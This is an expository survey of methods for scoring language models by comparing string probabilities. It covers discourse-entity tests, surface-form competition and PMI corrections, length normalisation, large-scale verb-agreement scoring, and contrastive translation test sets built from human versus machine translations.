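The breakdown by verb showed that the words of a reply also have frequencies of their own. Using each auxiliary equally often for both clauses keeps these frequencies from systematically raising or lowering the average, but they can still determine which reply wins on an individual item.

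Finally, both replies may be strings that the model would never write. Ranking all six auxiliaries partly checks for this, because it can show that another auxiliary ranks above both intended ones. But the researchers also chose those six and fixed the rest of the reply.

### The dog that John doesn't own

Schuster and Linzen studied a different question, and their controls deal with more of these faults. "It has a red collar" can sensibly follow "John owns a dog" but not "John doesn't own a dog", because then there is no dog for "it" to refer to. Linguists say that "a dog" introduces a discourse entity in the affirmative sentence but usually not in the negative one. One exception is "Mary didn't find a mistake. It was in the footnote", which is acceptable if the speaker has a particular mistake in mind.

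The obvious test is whether "It has a red collar" is more probable after the affirmative sentence than after the negative one. Both probabilities are for the same string, so it doesn't matter how common the words are in general. But Schuster and Linzen point out that comparing probabilities from two different contexts can go wrong. If a model assigns nearly all the probability to one continuation of a context, every other continuation gets a low probability, however sensible it is.

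They therefore added a control continuation, "It is not a big deal". Here "it" doesn't refer to a dog, so the sentence can follow either context. With R for the continuation about the dog and N for the control, a model passes an item if

P(R | owns) / [P(R | owns) + P(N | owns)] > P(R | doesn't own) / [P(R | doesn't own) + P(N | doesn't own)]

This amounts to asking whether R's probability rises relative to N's when the dog exists. The following invented numbers describe a model that, after "John owns a dog", assigns most of its probability to continuations that give the dog's name, leaving little for anything else.

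| | After "John owns a dog" | After "John doesn't own a dog" |
|---|---|---|
| "It has a red collar" (R) | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| "It is not a big deal" (N) | 0.0001 | 0.004 |
| R / (R + N) | 0.91 | 0.33 |

The model would fail a direct comparison, because R is twice as probable after the negative sentence. It passes with the control, because R is ten times as probable as N when John owns a dog and half as probable as N when he doesn't.

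Schuster and Linzen wrote 16 basic contexts by hand and made four contrasts from each, for 64 items. Besides negation, they contrasted "baked a cake" with "wants to bake a cake", "I know that" with "I doubt that", and "managed to" with "failed to". They tested four sizes of GPT-2 and the largest version of GPT-3, which was about a hundred times as large as the largest GPT-2. The models gave the expected result on almost every item for three of the contrasts, but did no better than chance on "know" and "doubt".

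The researchers also asked people which continuation made more sense, and some of the supposedly bad ones were reasonable. After "I doubt that Carla got a pet rat", participants often chose "It is very noisy at night", presumably because they took the noise as a reason for the doubt. In the contexts with "wants to", some participants chose the past-tense continuation because they treated the tense as a typing mistake. The researchers' wording also affected the human results, so the models' failure on "know" and "doubt" is hard to interpret.

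The successes were also questionable, because a model could pass without keeping track of any dog. It might have learned only that people often follow a negative statement with an "it" that refers to nothing in particular, as in "It is not a big deal". The control would then become more probable after "doesn't own a dog". The control continuation corrects for differences between the two contexts, but it is also hand-written and can have its own associations with words like "not" and "failed".

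### Two nouns in four orders

For their next experiment, Schuster and Linzen put two nouns into each context, as in "John owns a dog but he doesn't own a cat". They compared "The dog follows him wherever he goes" with the same sentence about the cat. Both continuations follow the same context, so this design needs no control continuation. Every context also contains both an affirmative and a negative clause, so a habit of following negation with a vague "it" no longer helps a model.

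A model might still prefer "dog" to "cat" for no good reason. To deal with this, the researchers swapped the nouns and also changed the order of the clauses, which gave four versions of each context:

- John owns a dog but doesn't own a cat.
- John owns a cat but doesn't own a dog.
- John doesn't own a cat but owns a dog.
- John doesn't own a dog but owns a cat.

They also wrote continuations for which the right answer is the other noun. After the first version, "The cat that he liked had been adopted by someone else" makes sense because it refers to a new cat that John never owned. The same sentence about the dog is odd. A model that always picked the noun from the affirmative clause would do well on the ordinary continuations and badly on these. There were 512 items in total, and this time people gave the expected answer on almost all of them.

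The models did worse than people. On the ordinary continuations, all except the smallest GPT-2 beat chance on three of the four contrasts, but only GPT-3 clearly beat chance on "wants to". On the continuations about a new cat, GPT-3 was above chance throughout, while most of the smaller models were at chance or sometimes below it.

Schuster and Linzen also used a stricter score, which counts an item only if the model gets all four versions right. A model that always prefers "dog" scores 50% when each version counts separately, but zero under the stricter rule. The two smallest GPT-2 models chose the same noun in all four versions for about 52% and 44% of items, compared with 7% for GPT-3. A similar rule for Kim and colleagues' pairs of auxiliaries would give no credit for a preference for "did".

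All the models scored much lower when they had to get all four versions right. *LIEDER* (Zhu and Frank, 2024) reports that GPT-3's score was barely above 50%. That is still well above chance, since random guessing would get all four right only once in sixteen tries. If a model's mistakes were independent, a model that got 85% of the individual versions right would get all four right only 52% of the time.

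Zhu and Frank reanalysed the 2022 data and found that the models did better when the clause introducing the entity came last, right before the continuation. So some of the failures depended on the distance between that clause and the continuation, and not only on whether the model had understood the negation. People in their own experiment also tended to prefer the shorter distance, which makes it harder to treat this as purely a defect in the models.

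Zhu and Frank also tested seven newer base models, from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT families. These models scored at or near the maximum on a test of whether they gave "The dog is very cute" a higher probability after a context with one dog than after a context with none. Zhu and Frank compared probabilities across contexts without using a control continuation, so their test was open to the problem that Schuster and Linzen had described, but the scores were so high that the problem probably did little harm.

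The newer models had more trouble with "John owns a dog and Mark owns a dog too". With two dogs, "The dog is very cute" should become less acceptable, since it isn't clear which dog the speaker means. Models often failed to show this drop, and they gave "the dog" too much probability compared with "the dogs" in the same context. When Zhu and Frank changed the second clause to "Mark owns a different dog", accuracy rose significantly. They conclude that the models had not reliably taken the second "a dog" to mean a second animal. A researcher who had used only the version with "different" would have judged the same models more favorably.

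### A check on sampled text

Swapping nouns controls for noun frequency, but each test still used one hand-written sentence about the dog and one about the cat. Schuster and Linzen warned that a model might assign both sentences very low probability. A poor score could then underestimate the model's ability, and it would have little bearing on the text the model generates for people.

They therefore gave the two-noun contexts to GPT-3 and the largest GPT-2 and had each model write the next sentence. The sentence only had to begin with "the", which made references to the earlier nouns more common. GPT-3 sampled at a temperature of 0.7, and GPT-2 drew each token from the 40 most probable. A linguistics student who didn't know the purpose of the study then marked which expressions referred back to the context, and to which noun.

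Given the context "Chris managed to knit a hat but failed to knit a bag", GPT-3 continued with "The bag is not stuffed", although there was no bag. The table gives the share of expressions that referred back to each kind of noun.

| Model | Noun that introduced an entity | Noun that did not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 52.3% | 21.1% |
| Largest GPT-2 | 43.8% | 22.3% |

Both models regularly made the mistake of referring to things that didn't exist, though they referred to things that did about twice as often. The fixed pairs had also shown that the models were sensitive to the difference but unreliable, so the choice of continuations had not produced the main result in this case.

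Sampling sentences avoids two faults that remain when nouns are swapped. The student counted any reference to the dog, however the model worded it, and the model had written every sentence itself. Word frequency still affected what the models wrote, but the contexts used each noun in both roles, so a general tendency to write "dog" would not favour the dogs that existed. The check relied on a single annotator to judge what each sentence referred to, and the researchers had also chosen the opening word.

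Kim and colleagues ran no such check, so their study leaves open whether the models would have addressed the main point in their own replies. Kim and Misra (2025) later reused the same 300 sentences in *Hey, wait a minute*, with replies sampled from the models being tested.

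## Can a scoring formula correct for answers that have many wordings?

Suppose a model responds to the main point of a remark half the time, with that probability split evenly among 1,000 wordings. Each wording then has a probability of 0.0005. If a single reply about the side remark has a probability of 0.01, it is 20 times as likely as any of those wordings. The model will therefore fail a forced-choice test that pairs this reply with any one of them.

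The probability of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that express it. One string's probability is therefore a lower bound on the probability of its meaning, and comparing two lower bounds doesn't show which meaning is more probable. Multiple-choice benchmarks have the same problem when researchers score each answer as a string, and most of the proposed corrections come from work on those benchmarks.

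### Bathtubs and whirlpool baths

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so different wordings of the same answer take probability from each other. One of their examples is the question "A human wants to submerge himself in water, what should he use?", with the options "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". Only the whirlpool bath makes sense. But a model may put most of its probability on "bathtub", a correct answer that isn't an option, and leave so little for "whirlpool bath" that "puddle" gets a higher probability.

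In another example, the question is which North American nation has the most people. GPT-3 gave "Canada" a lower probability than "USA" but a higher one than "U.S. of A."

Their correction uses pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which measures how much a question x raises the probability of an answer y:

PMI(x, y) = log [P(y | x) / P(y)] = log [P(x | y) / P(x)]

A rare phrase like "whirlpool bath" has a low probability after the question, but it also has a low probability in general, so the ratio can still be high. The difficulty is P(y), the probability of the answer with no context at all. GPT-2 and GPT-3 had no training in estimating this for fragments of text, and the estimates varied wildly. Holtzman and colleagues therefore replaced it with the answer's probability after a short neutral string d, which they call a domain premise. This gives domain-conditional PMI:

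score(y) = log P(y | x) − log P(y | d)

One test item begins "The bar closed because" and offers "it was crowded" and "it was 3am". Bars usually close because it is late, but GPT-3 gave the first ending a higher probability. The domain premise is just the word "because". The −16 in the table is roughly the value Holtzman and colleagues report. The other log-probabilities are invented to show how the choice reverses.

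| | "it was crowded" | "it was 3am" |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability after "The bar closed because" | −14 | −16 |
| Log-probability after "because" | −15 | −21 |
| Difference | 1 | 5 |

The second form of the PMI equation provides another way to avoid competition. P(x) is the same for every option, so the option with the highest PMI is also the one that makes the question most probable. Holtzman and colleagues rearranged the items to score "the bar closed" after "It was crowded so" and after "It was 3 AM so". In the original order, changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the log-probability of the correct ending from about −16 to about −20. In the reversed order, the log-probability of "the bar closed" was about −12 with either time.

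### What the correction gained

Holtzman and colleagues compared the formulas on 16 sets of questions, using eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Domain-conditional PMI was best or tied for best on 62.5% to 86.7% of the sets, depending on the model. The table shows the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 on five of the sets.

| Questions | Summed log-probability | Per token | Domain-conditional PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
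| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2% | 82.8% | 89.2% |
| ARC-Easy (school science exams) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

The last two rows are exceptions because an answer's general probability helps identify the correct one, and the formula removes that clue. Many correct answers in ARC-Easy are stock phrases, which the formula penalises for being common. HellaSwag's wrong endings came from an early language model and are often strange even without the prompt. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) later deleted the HellaSwag prompts or replaced them with filler text, and about 68% of the models' choices stayed the same.

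Holtzman and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to reduced competition because all the formulas do about equally well on the reversed COPA items. But if competition had been lowering the accuracy of summed log-probability, reversing the items should have raised it. Accuracy rose for four of the eight models, fell for three, including the largest GPT-3, and stayed the same for one. The reversed sentences may be less natural, as the researchers suggest, but the result is also consistent with other explanations.

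The algebra shows what the division can do. If M is the meaning of y, the probability of y after the question is P(M | x) times the share of M's probability that this wording gets. If the wording gets the same share after the neutral string, the shares cancel:

P(y | x) / P(y | d) = P(M | x) / P(M | d)

The score no longer depends on the particular wording, but it measures how much the prompt *raises* the probability of a meaning, not how probable that meaning is. In the opening example, suppose that after a neutral string the main-point replies have a total probability of 0.25, or 0.00025 each, and the reply about the side remark has a probability of 0.001. The prompt doubles the probability of each main-point reply and multiplies that of the side-remark reply by ten. The side-remark reply still scores higher, although the model responds to the main point half the time.

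This could easily happen with real replies. Hardly anyone asks "Oh, which part of Leeds?" unless someone has just mentioned Leeds, so the remark about the sister and her bakery greatly raises that reply's probability. "Good for her!" can follow almost any good news, so the remark raises its probability much less.

The formula is better suited to correcting a fixed preference for one word, like the invented model's preference for "did" over "has". Dividing by the general probabilities cancels that preference and leaves the main clause's auxiliary twice as probable as the other one, whether it is "did" or "has". The correction only requires a neutral string after which "did" has the same advantage over "has".

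### When competition can't change the answer

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, pointed out that earlier work had measured accuracy and never competition itself. A formula could raise accuracy for some other reason. They defined the amount of competition as the probability that goes to unlisted wordings of the listed answers:

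SFC = Σ [P(all wordings of a | x) − P(a | x)], summed over the answer choices a

Nobody can usually compute the first term, because that would require a complete list of wordings. But the total can't exceed the probability left over after adding up the listed answers. This gives a condition under which competition cannot have changed the prediction:

1 − (sum of the listed answers' probabilities) < P(top answer) − P(second answer)

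Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35. Even if the remaining 0.1 all belonged to other words for a puddle, their combined probability with "puddle" would be only 0.45. The two strings in the opening example differ by only 0.0095 and have a combined probability of 0.0105, which leaves 0.9895 for everything else. Competition could therefore have determined the result, although failing the condition doesn't prove that it did. Two hand-written sentences will almost never meet the condition, because their probabilities are so small.

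Multiple-choice tests can rule out an effect of competition between wordings if the prompt lists the answers. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six models on three benchmarks, using prompts that contained only the question, the question with a list of answers, or the question with lettered answers. With lettered answers and one worked example, every model put nearly all its probability on the listed choices. For the instruction-tuned models, two worked examples were enough to rule out an effect of competition on at least 95% of the items in each benchmark.

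Prompts that put more probability on the answer choices didn't reliably improve accuracy. Two base models, GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, were most accurate with the question-only prompt, which put the least probability on the choices. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, the rank correlation between probability on the choices and accuracy was −0.84 for curie, but 1.00 for the instruction-tuned FLAN-T5. The base model davinci's accuracy hardly changed between prompts.

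A further experiment shows why a model can put much more probability on the answer choices without becoming much more accurate. Listing the choices without the question raised the probability on them from 0% to 67% on MMLU, averaged over the models, but changed accuracy by only about 6 points. Adding the question then added about 3 points of probability and 12 points of accuracy. The model can get the wording from the list alone, and the question helps it distinguish the right answer from the wrong ones.

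Wiegreffe and colleagues found that domain-conditional PMI always improved accuracy when the prompt left out the answer choices, but generally lowered the strongest models' accuracy when the prompt included them. They therefore recommend normalisation for base models with question-only prompts, and lettered answers without normalisation for instruction-tuned models. That advice suits exam questions, but listing two possible replies to a remark in the prompt changes the task, because the model is then asked to choose between the replies instead of being scored on how likely it is to produce each one.

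### Short strings and long strings

Length can also decide a comparison. Here are two replies to the remark about the bakery, with invented token counts and scores:

| | "Whereabouts in Leeds?" | "Oh, that's lovely, what kind of bakery is it?" |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 5 | 13 |
| Summed log-probability | −10.0 | −19.5 |
| Log-probability per token | −2.0 | −1.5 |

The model fails the item on the summed score and passes it on the per-token score. Every added token lowers the sum, so summing favours short strings. The per-token score favours strings made up mostly of predictable tokens. These strings are often long, because later tokens have more context before them. Adding a token with a probability of 0.9 to the bakery reply would make the whole string less probable but raise its per-token score from −1.5 to −1.4.

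The summed score correctly measures how likely the model is to write each string. With these numbers, the model would write the Leeds reply more than 13,000 times as often as the bakery reply. The per-token score doesn't measure this, but people use it in the hope of getting closer to the meaning. Holtzman and colleagues suggest this might work because a string's number of tokens may roughly track how rare the string is in general. Dividing by length would then be a crude version of dividing by prior probability.

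Per-token scores also depend on how a model splits text into tokens. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* points out that two models that assign each string the same probability can still have different per-token scores. Dividing by the number of bytes or characters instead avoids this but still favors longer strings. On HellaSwag, Chizhov and colleagues found that a small Llama 3.2 model, scored per token, was 72% accurate when the correct answer was the longest and 59% accurate when it wasn't. Per-byte scores also correlated with length.

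Softer length corrections have the same problem. Ide and colleagues tested PenLP, which divides a sentence's log-probability by a dampened version of its length, on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. PenLP became less accurate as the ungrammatical sentence grew longer than the grammatical one, the reverse of the bias in summed log-probability.

Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, estimated the right amount of correction from data. They started from a standard formula that subtracts the log-probability the words would have from their frequencies alone, then divides by length. They added two adjustable numbers, β and γ:

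score = (p − βu + γ) / ℓ

Here p is the sentence's log-probability, u is the sum of the log-frequencies of its tokens, and ℓ is its length. The standard formula sets β to 1 and γ to 0. Tjuatja and colleagues fitted β and γ to people's acceptability ratings of 1,450 sentences, separately for each model. In every model β was below 1 and γ was above 0, so the standard formula had corrected too much for both word frequency and length. Fitting them raised the correlation with human ratings by up to 0.17. Larger models needed less correction for frequency, so a formula tuned on one model may be wrong for another. A researcher testing replies would also need human ratings to fit β and γ, and acceptability ratings don't show how often people would say a sentence.

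### Choosing a formula

The formula matters less when the strings are similar in length and the researcher wants to predict human judgments. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) found that accounting for token counts improved predictions of people's choices between two sentences by only 0.95% on average and did not change the ranking of the models.

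On multiple-choice benchmarks, the best formula depends on the questions. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) compared four formulas on ten benchmarks and 15 base models. For all 15 models, the most accurate formula was a version of PMI on OpenBookQA and log-probability divided by the number of characters on HellaSwag. The standard it proposes uses different formulas for different benchmarks. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) follows this practice, with PMI for three benchmarks and division by characters for five others, but uses unadjusted log-probability for BLiMP.

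Choosing the formula with the highest accuracy makes sense for getting as many correct answers as possible from a model, but it is a poor way to find out whether models take up the main point of a remark. It assumes that a higher score is closer to the truth, so a formula that happens to favour the main-point replies, perhaps because they are longer, would be chosen.

Recent results give little reason to expect a single formula to correct for answers that have many wordings. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) applied PMI and length normalisation to models that answer questions about images. Both methods raised accuracy when the correct option was shorter and lowered it when the correct option was longer, so average accuracy rose only slightly or fell.

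*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compared how well evaluation methods tracked models during training. One measure was how clearly a method separated the models from random guessing. On that measure, pointwise mutual information (PMI) beat the alternatives in 66% of comparisons for models with 2 billion parameters, but in only 17% for models with 7 billion or more. The larger group included only three models.

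They also scored six Norwegian models, each trained on different text, in two ways. One used unadjusted log-probability and the other divided it by the number of characters. The rankings were largely reversed, with the model that came first in one coming last in the other. The two methods also differed in question format, measure of success and way of averaging, so the formula may account for only part of the reversal.

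### Adding up the wordings

All these formulas reweight the strings the researcher supplied. They can reduce the effect of a rare word or an extra clause, but they don't add the probability of wordings the researcher left out. The direct remedy for competition between wordings would be to list every wording of each answer, add up their probabilities and compare the sums.

Adding up the probabilities of an answer's variants works when the answers are very short. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026), models choose one of four ratings, and each rating's probability is the sum of its versions with and without a space in front. Total scores from 0 to 24 are more complicated because "1" is also the beginning of "12", so the intended rule multiplies the probability of "1" by the chance that the next token isn't a digit. Katz (2026), in *Extending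 Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, also uses numerical ratings, but tries to limit competition between variants by keeping the prompt format consistent instead of adding them up.

A conversational reply has no such list. If each word in a ten-word reply had three interchangeable versions, the reply would have 59,049 wordings, not counting changes in word order or length. The researcher would also have to decide which wordings mean the same thing. Many words are only partial synonyms, and "Has she baked before?" responds to the news about the bakery but doesn't paraphrase "Oh, what kind of bakery?"

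A partial list of wordings raises the lower bound, but it can introduce a new bias. In the opening example, 21 wordings of the main point add up to 0.0105, slightly more than the probability of the single reply about the side remark. If the researcher adds another wording of that reply with a probability of 0.001, the side remark again has the higher total. The result therefore depends on how many wordings the researcher thought of for each side. It is certain only when the probability outside both lists is smaller than the gap between their sums.

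Wiegreffe and colleagues mention an approximation from earlier work, which samples answers from the model and groups those with the same meaning. They note that it is noisy. But for the model in the opening example, about 50 of 100 sampled replies would address the main point, give or take 5 or so, and the exact wording the researcher wrote down would probably not appear.

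## Does a preference between fixed strings predict what a model will write?

People who use a language model see only the text it writes, which may contain neither of the strings in a forced-choice test. Two studies examined whether a model's preference between fixed strings predicts what it writes. *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Newman, Ang and colleagues, 2021) studied subject-verb agreement in English and found that a model can do well on the few verbs in a test but badly on many others, or fail on a test verb but correctly conjugate the verbs it would actually use. *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation* (Vamvas and Sennrich, 2021) studied machine translation and found that a test can indicate errors that the system almost never makes.

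### Any verb, or the verb the model would use

Agreement tests usually try only a handful of verbs in each sentence. People take a high score to mean either that the model can put any verb into the right form, which Newman and colleagues call systematicity, or that whatever verb the model writes will probably have the right form, which they call likely behaviour. They argue that a test with a few hand-picked verbs measures neither.

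Their example uses a hypothetical model that can continue "The keys to the cabinet" with only two verbs, "be" and "exist". The model correctly prefers "are" to "is" but wrongly prefers "exists" to "exist". The correct forms have a total probability of 0.7. The individual numbers below are invented to fit that total.

| Verb | Correct form | Incorrect form |
|---|---|---|
| be | are: 0.6 | is: 0.1 |
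| exist | exist: 0.1 | exists: 0.2 |

This model scores 1.0 on a test of only "be" and 0.5 on a test of both verbs. When it continues the sentence by sampling, it writes a correct form 70% of the time.

Newman and colleagues generalise the last two numbers. Let c be the words that come before the verb, L a long list of verbs, and v₊ and v₋ the correct and incorrect forms of a verb v. Their two scores are then

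Equally weighted score = the share of verbs in L for which P(v₊ | c) > P(v₋ | c)

Model-weighted score = Σ P(v₊ | c) / Σ [P(v₊ | c) + P(v₋ | c)], with both sums over every verb in L

The equally weighted score gives a verb that the model would almost never write the same weight as "are", while the model-weighted score weights each verb in proportion to its probability. The model-weighted score assumes plain sampling. Under greedy decoding, the imaginary model would write "are" every time and never make a mistake here, even though its model-weighted score is only 0.7.

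### A thousand verbs instead of a few

To apply these scores, Newman and colleagues collected 3,562 verbs. For each model, they kept the verbs whose singular and plural forms were both single tokens, which left 1,265 for GPT-2 and 980 for one version of BERT. They put these verbs into sentence templates from Marvin and Linzen and from BLiMP. The table shows some of the results for the largest GPT-2.

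| Sentences | Usual verbs | Equally weighted | Model-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Sentential complement | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| Prepositional phrase before the verb | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Object relative clause before the verb | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| BLiMP | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

A sentential complement is a clause that depends on another verb, such as "the author laughs" in "The pilots said the author laughs". GPT-2 scored 0.89 on these clauses with the usual verbs but only 0.65 with the full list. Its model-weighted score was 0.96, so it would rarely write the wrong form of a verb on the list.

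Newman and colleagues warn against comparing GPT-2's 0.96 directly with its 0.89 on the usual test, so the higher number doesn't show that GPT-2 behaves better than that test suggests. The model-weighted score adds up probabilities, while the other two scores count how often the correct form is more probable than the incorrect one. A model that gave the correct form 51% of the probability for every verb would have an equally weighted score of 1.00 and a model-weighted score of 0.51.

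The usual score is a poor forecast of what a model will write, as the prepositional phrases show. Their score of 0.96 would imply 4 errors in 100 sampled verbs, but the model-weighted score implies 16.

Some of GPT-2's apparent mistakes may not be mistakes. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so after "The officer" it could give "experience" a high probability as a noun, as in "The officer experience is overwhelming". This can happen only when the verb comes right after its subject, as it does in the simple sentences and the sentential complements. But BERT's input included the full stop after the verb, which makes the noun reading unlikely, and one version of BERT still fell from 0.89 to 0.67 on sentential complements. The noun reading therefore can't explain the whole drop.

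The choice of verbs can also make a model look worse, as one example from BERT shows. The usual test fills the gap in "The senators that the skater ___ are young" with forms of "like", "hate" and "love". The verb should be singular to agree with "skater", but BERT gave "like" a higher probability than "likes", so it scored two out of three. None of the three verbs was among BERT's ten most probable words for the gap. For the verbs that BERT rated most likely, it ranked the singular and plural forms correctly each time.

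| Correct form | Probability | Incorrect form | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| meets | 0.20 | meet | 0.048 |
| encounters | 0.057 | encounter | 0.023 |
| sees | 0.057 | see | 0.019 |

Even with these probabilities, a model can write an incorrect form. The incorrect forms have 0.09 of the 0.404 total probability in the table, so plain sampling among these six words would produce an incorrect one more than a fifth of the time. Choosing the most probable word would always produce "meets".

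The decoding rule therefore affects how often a model makes mistakes. For one version of BERT and sentences with object relative clauses, Newman and colleagues estimated that sampling from the whole distribution would give a correct verb form 91% of the time, compared with 97% for nucleus sampling from only the top 60% of the probability. The equally weighted score was above 0.94 for verbs in the top 90% of the distribution and below 0.80 for verbs in the bottom 0.001%. The second score rests on less data because few verbs on the list fall so low in the distribution.

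### Should very unlikely verbs count?

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in Pythia-70M. Solinsky and Pakhomov compared the singular and plural forms of 367 verbs. After "The dogs that the cat sees", the model gave the incorrect "shoots" a probability of 0.00007 and the correct "shoot" 0.00005. Such reversals were common among improbable verbs but did not occur among probable ones. They conclude that the model doesn't make these errors in its own text unless the temperature is quite high. Pythia-70M, with 70 million parameters, is tiny by current standards, and much larger models may make fewer of these errors or none.

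The two teams treat such errors differently. Newman and colleagues count them as evidence that the model hasn't learned agreement as a general rule. Solinsky and Pakhomov want to measure how strongly the model prefers singular or plural verbs overall, so they treat the errors as noise and give improbable verbs less weight. Both choices are reasonable. A test of general knowledge of the rule should include "shoot", because someone who knows English can say it is the right form even though dogs don't shoot. A forecast of the model's output can almost ignore the verb, because the model is unlikely to write it there.

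A verb can be improbable because it is rare in general or because it doesn't fit the sentence. In *LongTail-Swap*, Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues (2025) studied rare words in sentences where they fit. They tested 16 small models, half trained on 10 million words and half on 100 million. A larger language model wrote sentences containing words from the training text, such as "The strategist analyzes" and "The strategists analyze". The researchers then swapped the nouns to make ungrammatical versions.

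In the models trained on 10 million words, average accuracy on agreement was 12.6 percentage points lower for the rarest words than for the most frequent ones. In the other models, it was 7.9 points lower. On a test of word meaning, the drops were 31.9 and 29.1 points. So these models handled agreement with rare words much better than the meanings of those words. This suggests that poor fit may explain more of Newman and colleagues' low scores than rarity does. The comparison is indirect, though, because Algayres and colleagues varied the subject and Newman and colleagues varied the verb.

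Tests with fixed word forms are still used. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models on Georgian Case Alignment* (2026) compares three case forms of a Georgian noun and requires the correct one to be the most probable of the three. It acknowledges that this measure of accuracy may leave out the model's most probable word.

### Looking for errors that translators don't make

Newman and colleagues could list a thousand verbs and add up their probabilities because each answer was one word. Nobody can list every translation of a sentence, so Vamvas and Sennrich instead checked whether a forced-choice test would show errors that they already had good reason to think translation systems don't make.

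A translation system assigns probabilities to German sentences given an English one. To test it for an error, researchers usually take a German translation written by a person, introduce the error, and check whether the system gives the original a higher score. Vamvas and Sennrich used the average log-probability per token as the score and tested two implausible hypotheses about translation from English to German.

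- Systems overuse the vague word "Ding", which means "thing". The edited sentence has "Ding" in place of a randomly chosen noun.
- Systems use the genitive case after prepositions that require the dative. Some German speakers do this because the genitive sounds more educated. The edited sentence has "seit des Tags" ("since the day") in place of "seit dem Tag".

Both errors are rare in the training data, and a translation system has no reason to try to sound educated. Vamvas and Sennrich also found that good and bad systems alike very rarely make either error in real translations. If a system often prefers the edited sentence, the test has therefore produced a false positive, since it reports an error the system rarely makes in practice.

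For comparison, they tested two errors that translation systems are known to make. One is dropping the prefix "un-", which turns "unerwartet" ("unexpectedly") into "erwartet" ("expectedly"). The other is leaving out a whole clause.

They trained three ordinary translation models and three distilled ones. Each ordinary model translated the English training sentences, and a model about a fifth of its size learned from those translations.

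When the pairs were built from human translations, the distilled models preferred the original to the "Ding" version 94.7% of the time and the dative to the genitive 91.2% of the time. Read literally, the second figure suggests that the models prefer the wrong case in about one sentence in eleven.

### Measuring the distance from the model's own output

Vamvas and Sennrich trace the false positives to the human translations. A good human translation can be one that the system would never produce, so the test compares two improbable sentences. They call a test's average distance from the system's own output its distributional discrepancy:

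Discrepancy = average over all items of [score(the system's own translation) − score(whichever of the two test sentences scores higher)]

A value near zero means that at least one sentence in each pair is about as probable as what the model would write. The measure is mainly useful for comparing test sets on the same model, because scores from different models may not be on the same scale.

One of their examples is the sentence "Yesterday evening, the committee wanted to vote on the appointment." The scores come from a distilled model.

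| German sentence | Words for "committee" and "appointment" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own translation | Ausschuss, Ernennung | −0.09 |
| Human translation | Gremium, Personalie | −3.61 |
| Human translation with the error | Gremium, Ding | −2.34 |
| Another system's translation | Ausschuss, Ernennung | −0.09 |
| Another system's translation with the error | Ausschuss, Ding | −1.25 |

The model fails the pair based on the human translation, because "Ding" raises the score from −3.61 to −2.34, even though the edited sentence is ungrammatical because it has the wrong article for "Ding". But the model's own translation doesn't contain "Ding" and scores −0.09, far higher than either sentence. The item's discrepancy is −0.09 − (−2.34), or 2.25.

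"Personalie" is a good word for a personnel decision, but the model gives it such a low probability here that almost any frequent noun could score higher. Similarly, "did" scored higher than rarer auxiliaries in Kim and colleagues' test of replies. When the pair starts from the other system's translation, the familiar "Ernennung" scores well above "Ding", and the discrepancy is zero.

### Replacing the human translations

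Vamvas and Sennrich therefore rebuilt their tests from machine translations. They had commercial systems from Amazon, DeepL, Google and Microsoft each translate a quarter of the English sentences, then introduced the same errors as before. These systems were not the ones under test, but they tend to make similar, conventional word choices.

A machine translation may already contain the error, so each one needed checking. In the test of "un-", for instance, there were three possibilities:

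- If the machine translation had the same word as the human one, such as "unerwartet", the researchers accepted it as correct.
- If it had the word from the edited version, such as "erwartet", they checked it by hand. In most of these rare cases the human translation turned out to be wrong. When the machine translation was wrong, they used it as the incorrect sentence and wrote the correct one themselves.
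- If it had neither word, they dropped the item, because they couldn't check it automatically.

The new tests were much closer to what the models would write. The discrepancy fell from 1.2–1.3 to 0.3–0.4 for the ordinary models, and from 2.5–2.8 to 0.7–1.1 for the distilled models. Accuracy rose for every error, as the table shows.

| Error | Ordinary models, human text | Ordinary models, machine text | Distilled models, human text | Distilled models, machine text |
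|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ding" (implausible) | 99.1% | 99.9% | 94.7% | 98.7% |
| Genitive for dative (implausible) | 95.4% | 99.9% | 91.2% | 99.6% |
| Missing "un-" (plausible) | 94.0% | 96.7% | 78.3% | 93.9% |
| Missing clause (plausible) | 75.5% | 87.7% | 71.3% | 86.3% |

Most of the false positives disappeared. The plausible errors became less frequent but did not disappear, as one would expect if the models really make them. Vamvas and Sennrich also tested a stronger combination of several models. With machine translations, it was at least 99.8% accurate on seven of the eight error types, but only 87.1% on missing clauses. With human translations, even this combination seemed to favour the wrong genitive in nearly 6% of cases.

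The choice of text also changes how the models compare. On the test for a missing "un-", the distilled models were almost 16 points behind the ordinary ones when the test used human translations, but less than 3 points behind when it used machine translations. This could matter to someone choosing a translation system, because dropping "un-" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

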